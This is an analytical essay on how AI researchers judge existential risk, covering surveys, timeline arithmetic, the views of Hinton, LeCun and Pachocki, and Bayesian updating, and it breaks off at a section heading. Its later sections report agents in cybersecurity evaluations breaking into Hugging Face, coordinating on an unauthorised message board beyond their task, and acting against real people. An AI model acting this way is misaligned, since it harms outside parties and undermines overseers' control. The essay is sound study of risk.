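In the summer of 2024, the University College London team asked researchers an open question about the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that about 3 percent named existential risk, the team's category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). When asked about the overall balance, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

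The team started from 43,325 papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. It emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who began the survey, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses, from about 4 percent of those invited. Some respondents were scientists who apply AI in other fields or social scientists who study it, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations. The results are therefore mostly about people at some distance from the largest models, and they do not separate frontier-lab staff from other company researchers.

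The open question has an advantage over ESPAI's, which critics accused of leading respondents towards answers about extinction. It didn't prompt the UCL respondents with a disaster, and in 2024 few of them named one. But it allowed only one answer, so a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent may still name faked videos, because she is certain of those and sees them every week. The UCL figure of 3 percent is a share of respondents, so it doesn't contradict ESPAI's median of 5 percent, which is a probability. The 87 percent has a similar limitation, since it includes anyone who sees enormous risks and equally enormous benefits.

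The share of researchers worried about advanced AI also depends on how one groups the answers. The team used 51 categories and could assign each answer up to three. It put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", a separate category from existential risk and alignment. Adding those three categories to "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" gives at most 12 percent, more than any single category in the list. But nearly 25 percent gave an answer about bad or careless use, so the team's broad conclusion still holds.

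O'Donovan and colleagues also take the results as support for "distance lends enchantment", arguing that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. This seems to me their weakest inference. A wide range of worries shows that researchers differ from one another, but each may be quite sure of their own view. The team would also need answers to the same open question from people further away, and it reports none.

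It does compare researchers with the public on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28 percent of the public thought they did, about three times the share among researchers a year later. This fits the far side of MacKenzie's curve, where outsiders are distrustful. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but the team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest.

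In the survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent against 4) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9 percent against 7). The team does not report a difference by employer for existential risk. Beliefs about AGI made a clearer difference. Among researchers who considered it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

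These results appeared in March 2026, about 20 months after respondents gave their answers. They are a reasonable guide to what the wider field was thinking about in mid-2024, but a poor guide to what frontier-lab staff thought when the paper came out.

### What researchers say in interviews about automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a much smaller study of people much closer to the labs. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier companies (defined in the study as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left such a company, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and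 urgent risks from AI.

Their main reason was that faster AI research would speed up every other danger. Field and colleagues found this concern in 18 transcripts, and the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it in 17. Six participants worried that whoever automated AI research would gain a lead no one could overcome, and six that researchers like themselves would lose their jobs or their relevance. Not all of these worries are about extinction, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is not a count of people who expect it.

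The study by Field and colleagues also does not describe AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Although the team sought out contrarians, many participants already had a professional interest in the subject. The interviewer spent most of an hour on automated AI research and asked participants how worried they were about it compared with other AI risks.

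Comparing participants with each other is more useful, since they were all asked the same core questions. Frontier-lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Most of the participants who did not dismiss the possibility of self-improving AI but showed little concern about the risks were also academics.

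All the frontier-lab participants said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. In academia, however, a professor said people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a doctoral student said anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics may therefore have worries that they don't mention to colleagues, though they had less reason to hide them in these anonymous interviews.

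This is the best evidence in these studies that closeness goes with worry, but it fits MacKenzie and Collins's theory badly, because the people nearest the work agreed more about where it was heading than the people slightly further away. The theory could still fit if lab staff were placed in the trough, as committed people who each see only part of the system. But if the same group can be placed inside or outside the trough, the theory doesn't predict much.

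The divide was also far from complete. The study included only 11 current and former frontier-lab researchers, so at least nine of the 20 people who named automated AI research as a leading risk came from elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, at least four of the nine academics must have named it. One frontier-lab researcher thought change would be gradual and objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try".

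### Whether familiarity with the arguments explains the difference

A person can train large AI models for years without reading any safety research, so working closely with AI systems is different from knowing the arguments about their dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10 percent of those he contacted. Most were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and what they believed about the risks.

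One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), explaining only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

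Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. It is at least as plausible that worry leads people to read about safety. His experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a lack of exposure is the main cause. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI misuse, and then asked about their beliefs again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. The passages took only a few minutes to read, so the experiment is a weak test of what knowing the field would do.

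People can also know the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In Field's sample, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

The survey also allows a comparison by type of work. The figures below are average agreement before the reading, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

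| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

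Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, and slightly less likely to say that AGI was too far away to matter. With fewer than 20 people from industry, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, as one would expect, since people often choose safety research because they are worried about AI. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship.

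### Seeing more, or believing more to begin with

Most of the difference between 3 percent in one study and 20 out of 25 in the other comes from what the researchers asked and whom they recruited. The same person could have contributed to both results by typing "misinformation" into a web form in 2024 and then, after 40 minutes of conversation about automated AI research in 2025, agreeing that such automation was among the most urgent risks. AI also advanced during the year between the two studies.

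Differences in the questions asked can't explain the divide within the interviews. Some participants at the labs attributed it to what they had seen. One described watching successive models disprove arguments against further progress, an experience he thought people outside the labs lacked. This is a good reason to take lab staff seriously about the speed of progress, but a less direct reason to defer to them about danger, since seeing that a model has become better at programming doesn't by itself show whether people will keep control of it.

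Participants at the labs also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. A person who expects AGI soon has more reason to want a job building it, and would hold that belief before seeing anything confidential. But selection on fear could work the other way, because someone who thinks AGI is both near and likely to be catastrophic may refuse to help build it. The labs might then mostly employ people who expect AGI soon but fear it less than others with the same forecast, though departures also change who is left.

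Colleagues may also influence how much researchers worry. There is a hint of this in the interviews, where a professor from China said that AI companies there were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money. If working on advanced models were enough to make people take an intelligence explosion seriously, the idea would probably be spreading among those companies' staff too. But this is one person's impression, and Field and colleagues call their international evidence limited.

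I would not conclude from these studies that frontier-lab capability researchers are more worried than academics. Field and colleagues had only seven current lab employees, recruited partly through the safety community, and do not say which of them worked on capabilities. The studies better support the narrower claim that lab researchers talk more about self-improving AI and more often see a clear path to it. It also seems a mistake to treat "industry" as a stand-in for frontier labs. The UCL team's company researchers were more likely to think the public too worried, but many of them may be building on models that others trained. If so, they would resemble MacKenzie's committed users, who are one step removed from the people who make a technology and more confident in it than they are.

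### A sample that would settle it

A better study would draw names at random from the staff lists of several frontier labs, which would need the companies' cooperation and an outside body to guarantee anonymity. It would record whether each person worked on capabilities or safety. In the same month, it would put the same questions to academics of similar age and specialism and to engineers who build products on the labs' models. It would ask separately how large people think the risk is and how worried they feel. Asking for a range as well as a best guess for the risk would test MacKenzie's idea directly, since people in the trough should give the narrowest ranges.

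If 40 percent of lab researchers and 30 percent of academics held some view, a study would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than were in any group in the interviews.

Even a large survey could not separate what people learn in a lab from what they believed on arrival if it were taken only once. The organisers would need to question new hires before they started and again a year or two later, and do the same with people who turned down offers. If both groups began with similar views and only those who joined grew more worried, selection could not fully explain the difference. Colleagues' influence still could, so the organisers would also need to compare staff who work with the newest unreleased models with staff at the same lab who don't have access to them.

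## How shorter timelines raise the estimated risk

Most of the frontier-lab researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed saw a clear path to AI that improves itself. Someone who comes to expect such AI sooner has a reason to worry more, even if they have learned nothing new about its dangers. A researcher may have believed for decades that advanced AI would be risky but given the risk little thought, because she expected such AI to arrive after her death. If she then sees a few striking results and concludes that it will arrive within ten years, her estimate of the risk in her own lifetime should rise.

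### The arithmetic of a nearer date

Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the product of two probabilities:

*risk by 2050 = chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 × chance of catastrophe by 2050 if it does*

Suppose a researcher puts the conditional risk, meaning the risk if advanced AI arrives, at 10 percent. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it arrives by 2050, her estimate of the overall risk by then is 4 percent. If new results raise her chance of arrival to 80 percent, her estimate doubles to 8 percent, even though she thinks advanced AI is as dangerous as before.

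She may also decide that an earlier arrival leaves too little time to prepare. If she therefore raises her conditional risk from 10 to 15 percent, her estimate for 2050 reaches 12 percent, triple her original estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason for this view in a 2015 New Yorker profile. He feared that learning to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than learning to build one. If control takes another 20 years of research, a machine that arrives in 30 years may be safe, but one that arrives in ten probably won't be.

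An earlier arrival could also make AI less dangerous. If advanced AI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, which safety researchers can already study, whereas a long delay might bring cheaper computers and many more groups able to build it. Whether an earlier arrival makes AI more dangerous is therefore a matter of judgement, but the doubling from 4 to 8 percent does not depend on that judgement because it follows from the rules of probability.

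A higher chance of arrival can raise the estimated risk by only a limited amount. If a researcher puts the conditional risk at 10 percent and is already 95 percent sure that advanced AI will arrive by 2050, becoming certain would raise her estimate of the risk by 2050 only from 9.5 to 10 percent. For the same reason, a shorter timeline raises the estimated risk most over the next decade or two, and barely changes it over all time if she always thought that advanced AI would come eventually.

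The formula also doesn't show the delay that may separate HLMI from a catastrophe. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, respondents who assumed that HLMI would exist gave a median chance of 10 percent that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within two years, and 60 percent within thirty. HLMI that arrives in 2049 has little time to cause a disaster by 2050. If it arrives in 2030 instead, the conditional risk by 2050 is higher simply because there are 19 more years in which something could go wrong.

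### Why the ESPAI median could stay at 5 percent

Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. This is partly because respondents had to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and judge its effect "in the long run", so they estimated the risk if HLMI is built, with no deadline. Expecting HLMI in 2047 instead of 2060 was not by itself a reason to change their answer.

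AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording of the three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. None of them tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Two of them also specify no date, so a shorter timeline could raise the answers to those two mainly among people who had doubted that advanced AI would ever come.

The third question was about disaster "within the next 100 years". That deadline fell in 2123, long after 2047, the year by which respondents as a group already gave HLMI an even chance. The mean answer was 14.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the same question without the time limit. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, respondents apparently placed about nine-tenths of the risk within the century. Bringing HLMI forward by 13 years would therefore move little extra risk inside the limit. There is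 also no answer from an earlier wave to compare with this one.

No survey wave up to 2023 included a risk question with a deadline a few decades away, the kind whose answers a shorter timeline would change. The published figures allow a rough guess at those answers. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. Linear interpolation gives about a 33 percent chance by 2047. In the 2023 forecast, the chance by 2047 was 50 percent. If the risk of an extremely bad outcome given HLMI was 5 percent in both years, the chance that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and eventually turn out extremely badly rose from about 1.7 to 2.5 percent. The survey could not have measured this increase of about half.

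The missing date does not explain everything. If respondents had thought that losing 13 years of preparation made HLMI more dangerous, their conditional estimates should have risen, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. Perhaps they did not expect the lost time to matter, or perhaps they did but something else outweighed it, such as the new attention to safety or a year of using chatbots that mostly behaved well.

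Repeating the calculation with the means, however, shows almost no change in the estimated risk by 2047. It was 4.6 percent in 2022 (33 percent of 14 percent) and 4.5 percent in 2023 (50 percent of 9 percent), because researchers had come to think HLMI more likely by 2047 but less likely to end terribly. The calculation multiplies figures for the whole group, so it would mislead if the people who expect HLMI soonest also think it the most dangerous. Still, it is a reason not to assume that asking about risk by a set date would have revealed a large hidden rise in worry.

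### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The LEAP panel has since answered questions with both dates and speeds. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. They considered two versions of the world in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

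| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who shared both estimates for 2100 could become more worried just by coming to think rapid progress is more likely. Ignoring anything between the two scenarios, a person who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6 percent. If they raise that chance to 50 percent, their estimate should rise to 6 percent.

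The fivefold gap probably exists partly because the experts think AI is more dangerous when it comes quickly. In the slow world, very powerful AI might still not exist by 2100, which could in principle explain the whole gap, but only if the experts gave such AI just a 20 percent chance or so of arriving in the remaining 70 years. That seems too low for a panel whose median forecast for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050.

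In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert thought a smaller disaster likely, giving a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

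The experts expected rapid progress to increase some harms by much less than a factor of five. Their median forecast for the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, about 50% more. It makes sense that time to prepare matters more for catastrophe, because banks and police can adjust to fraud as it grows, but a society that loses control of AI may not be able to regain it.

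The panel was mixed, so its views are better evidence of how informed people reason about speed than of what capability researchers believe. The two scenarios may also differ in ways other than speed, such as how much money and political support AI companies have. The organisers say only that the comparison "partially" identifies the added risk.

### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton's views are on record from before and after his forecast shortened. In 2015 a reporter for The New Yorker watched him talk with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was still pessimistic, because he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. He also doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence, since less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research,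 Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

For some years afterwards, Hinton thought that networks that learned from text were powerful but handled language less well than people do. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained much larger systems, he began to suspect that these systems worked better than the brain in some ways (Metz, 2023, *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). He compared current AI with the AI of five years earlier, imagined the same change again, and found the result frightening.

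Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes Geoffrey Hinton on his old forecast: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." He added that he obviously no longer thought so. People often misremember what they used to believe, but the record from 2015 supports his account.

In May 2023 he predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. By April 2025 his estimate was 4 to 19 years. The event was now a year closer, but the predicted dates had moved a year later, from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls this a significant acceleration from his estimates of two years earlier, which is true only in comparison with his forecasts before 2023. He did say that AI had developed even faster than he had thought.

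His statements in 2026 were blunter. In June, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his view that the new beings would soon be much smarter than people. In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Later that month, Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind. He saw "a significant chance of that", though he thought people could still do many things to prevent it. Kennedy also reports that he thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors.

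Much of this fits the formula. In Toronto, Hinton argued that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, which is almost what he had said in 2015. He seems to have been pessimistic about the conditional risk throughout, and his timeline changed more. If, for illustration, he had always put the conditional risk at 20 percent, his estimate of the risk by 2050 would have been close to zero while he expected no superintelligence before 2070. It would have risen to nearly 20 percent once he expected superintelligence by the mid-2040s.

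But his other views on AI changed too, so his case doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter timeline. His timeline shortened because he came to think that machines might learn better than brains do, which could also make them seem harder to control. In the 2025 interview he added that AI agents, which take actions in the world, are more dangerous than AI that only answers questions. His main fear has also shifted from what governments would do with AI to what AI might do by itself.

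### Yann LeCun's reasons for calm

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta for 12 years, so few people have been closer to the work. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* noted in 2023 that he did not quite agree with Hinton, and the disagreement has lasted. In May 2026, the podcast Unsupervised Learning advertised its interview with him, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, with the words "Why Hinton is Wrong".

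LeCun thinks that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are useful products but will not lead to human-level intelligence. To act sensibly, a machine must predict the results of its actions. It can then plan by comparing possible actions and choosing the one with the best result. LeCun calls the part that makes these predictions a world model, and he says language models lack one. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a machine to learn such a model from it. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which he said that machines would have to learn from video, sound and other noisy data that language model developers tend to ignore.

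His own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns to predict an abstract description of what will happen instead of every detail. For example, a system shown a glass sliding off a table is meant to predict that the glass will fall and break, but not where each splinter will land.

If LeCun is right, the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into language models will not produce human-level AI, and it is unlikely to arrive in the next few years. The near-term risk from it would then be low, however hard it might be to control. LeCun still thinks present systems can do harm. According to a summary of his January 2026 interview in Davos by Stellar Moments, in *Yann LeCun* (2026), he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". This is an engineer's ordinary worry that a machine will fail, since a system that can't foresee the results of its actions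 will sometimes do damage.

LeCun has reasons for calm other than a long timeline, and they may matter more. In a talk in October 2024 he suggested that getting his kind of system to work would take years, if not a decade, which is well within Hinton's range of 4 to 19 years. He differs from Hinton more about what happens once such a system works, and he gives a low conditional risk in the formula. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He also argues that a machine that plans by predicting outcomes can be built to reject any plan whose predicted outcome breaks a rule its designers set.

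Wiener's objection applies here because the designers would have to write the right rules, and a better planner will find more ways to satisfy a badly written rule. A machine that predicts and plans well is also closer than a chatbot to what Wiener feared. If LeCun were calm only because human-level AI is far off, the success of his own research would alarm him. But he could see human-level AI arrive on schedule without changing his mind if he is calm because he is confident it can be controlled.

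LeCun has a commercial interest in the argument because he founded a company to build world models after leaving Meta. But he has argued for years that language models can get only so powerful, according to a New York Times article quoted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). Language models have kept improving so far, which counts against any forecast that they would soon stall. Their improvement is not direct evidence about whether people could control a machine that planned well.

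### Disagreement between people

The idea that timelines explain who worries is at least as old as the current debate. Oren Etzioni, a member of the sceptical 2009 panel, told The New Yorker in 2015 that many of the disagreements came down to "what time scale you are thinking about". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought that AI was "eons away" and that discussing such dangers so early was ridiculous. Neither man argued in these remarks that advanced AI would be safe.

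Some ESPAI answers fit the same pattern. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called Russell's problem of over-literal machines very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31 percent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. People who take a danger seriously but think it is decades away would probably answer this way, though some respondents may have doubted that anyone could make progress on it yet.

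Comparisons between regions give mixed evidence that shorter timelines go with higher risk estimates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, against 5 percent for those educated in North America or Europe. But on the question about long-run outcomes, the Asian-educated group gave the worst outcome 5 percent, the same as the others, and gave the best outcome 15 percent, against 10 percent for North Americans. The groups also differ in other ways, including language and education.

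A 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute provides evidence that timelines are not the whole explanation. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. If the concerned group was certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, its estimate implies a 20 percent risk of catastrophe given that arrival. If the sceptics accepted the same conditional risk, they would have to give powerful AI only a 0.6 percent chance of arriving by 2100 to reach their estimate. Hardly anyone who follows the subject thinks the chance is that low, so the groups must have disagreed about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

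The participants spent weeks looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow their disagreement. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap. They disagreed less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time. Severe harm is a wider category than existential catastrophe, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Even so, the smaller gap suggests that part of the disagreement about 2100 was over how fast things would happen.

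The LEAP scenarios offer another check because they fix the speed of progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent. At the Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings at OpenAI and is now best known for his work on safety, said he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He must think AI capable of a takeover is at least that likely to exist by then, which is a short timeline. But the LEAP experts were told to imagine an equally short one, and most of them were far less worried. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

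Timelines seem better at explaining why one person becomes more worried than why two people disagree. A person's opinion about whether people could control advanced AI may rest on arguments that are rarely tested decisively, while new evidence about when it will arrive appears every few months. Experts are also so unsure of their forecasts that they could change them a lot without accepting anyone else's view of the danger. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

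The existing surveys could separate the two explanations further. AI Impacts has published its anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether the respondents who expected HLMI soonest also gave it the highest conditional risk. LEAP could be used to track changes within one person, because its questions cover both halves of the formula. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when the rapid-progress scenario would come about, and a few weeks later asked how dangerous that scenario would be. If the same people answer both questions again in a year or two, researchers will be able to see which half has changed.

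## How the behaviour of working systems changes researchers' minds

When Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose, he had to reason from checkers programs and an imaginary bottle factory. A researcher in 2026 can set a model to work for hours, see where it takes shortcuts and read some of its reasoning. These observations may change her estimate of the risk advanced AI would pose if built, even if she doesn't expect it any sooner.

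### How far one observation should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the danger is real as if it isn't. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance, or odds of 5 to 95, that AI built with present methods will eventually escape human control. She then sees a model do something that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds triple to 15 to 95, a probability of about 14 percent.

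Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, five of them dangerous, and she would see such behaviour in 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones. She would then see it in three dangerous futures and 19 safe ones, so seeing it should raise her estimate of the danger to 3 in 22, again about 14 percent. If she looked and saw nothing of the kind, she would be in one of the other 78 futures, two of which are dangerous, and her estimate should fall to about 2.6 percent.

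The two results average out to exactly the 5 percent she started with when each is weighted by how often it happens. This is true whatever numbers she uses, so a consistent researcher can't expect in advance that watching the systems will make her more worried. If she did expect that, she should already be more worried. Working systems give researchers a reason to change their minds, but the change could go in either direction. The systems' behaviour should have raised worry across the field only if it has, on the whole, been worse than researchers expected.

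People can also see the same evidence and still disagree widely. If an observation is three times as likely in a dangerous future as in a safe one, a likelihood ratio of three, it moves someone who put the risk at 50 percent to 75 percent. Someone who starts at 0.12 percent, like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, reaches only 0.36 percent. People also disagree about the ratio itself. An engineer who thinks a model's misbehaviour is an ordinary software fault would expect to see it about as often in a safe future as in a dangerous one, so her ratio is close to one and she has little reason to change her mind.

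### Pachocki's two kinds of evidence

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a capability researcher who helped to develop its reasoning models. These models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on 6 September, explains why he thought the situation called for "extreme caution". It begins with a night in the middle of 2023, when a research project called RLSlow had just produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office all night. He writes that they were trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about test scores or products.

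They had seen a new ability. Nothing in the story suggests that the model had misbehaved, so the night is an example of a shorter timeline causing worry, much like Hinton's change of mind. The story was also told from memory three years later, in an essay meant to alert people. If the memory is accurate, he was worried well before he said so publicly.

Some of Pachocki's evidence from 2026 is also about capability. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its current pace until AI improves itself. OpenAI published figures on this alongside his essay. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

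The rest of Pachocki's evidence is about how models behave. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", and writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The main difficulty is generalisation, meaning whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in unfamiliar situations. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, which works well on average but may fail in cases the training did not cover. His example of this failure came from OpenAI itself. Developers can also try to give a model a good character through the text it learns from. He fears that harder training then teaches the model to bend its principles until they permit whatever the goal requires, and thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

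### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly closed environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

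Pachocki finds it revealing which rules the agents kept. They did not try to manipulate people into helping them, evidently because that limit had carried over from their training. But they had learned some of the rules without learning to respect the purpose behind them, and they did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

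The break-in alone may be fairly weak evidence that AI threatens humanity. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems, and agents that are good at this may well get out of a badly secured test even if AI poses no such threat. Hacking skill and poor security don't explain as easily why so many agents worked together without anyone asking them to. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and reported researchers' view that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

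In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues for a high ratio. He has worked on AI for more than fifteen years and helped pioneer the training of language models' chains of thought. He had expected language models to become ordinary, limited technology, as earlier approaches to AI had after seeming mysterious at first. He still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people, but no longer thinks this limits the danger much. He accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the recent attacks by groups of agents, but argues that even someone who had known about every mistake in advance would not have predicted what the agents did, including sacrificing themselves for the good of the group. Their training had apparently given them goals that nobody intended and that were merely correlated with reward.

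A result nobody predicted is not necessarily evidence of danger, because it may have been improbable whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous. But this kind of surprise counts in his favour, because people who fear a loss of control have long predicted that AI systems would acquire unintended goals and go to extremes to achieve them, even if these people could not say which goals. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary tool did not predict this, though they can reply that new software often behaves strangely and that engineers usually fix it.

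The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported a similar incident in August, in which agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such cases across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by October.

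Each later incident should raise the odds by much less than the first, because the incidents happened in similar tests, to models that companies train in similar ways. After the first, researchers could expect another whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run. Multiplying the odds by three for every incident would wrongly treat them as independent, and two incidents would then take the researcher who started at 5 percent to 32 percent.

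### Less to read in the models' reasoning

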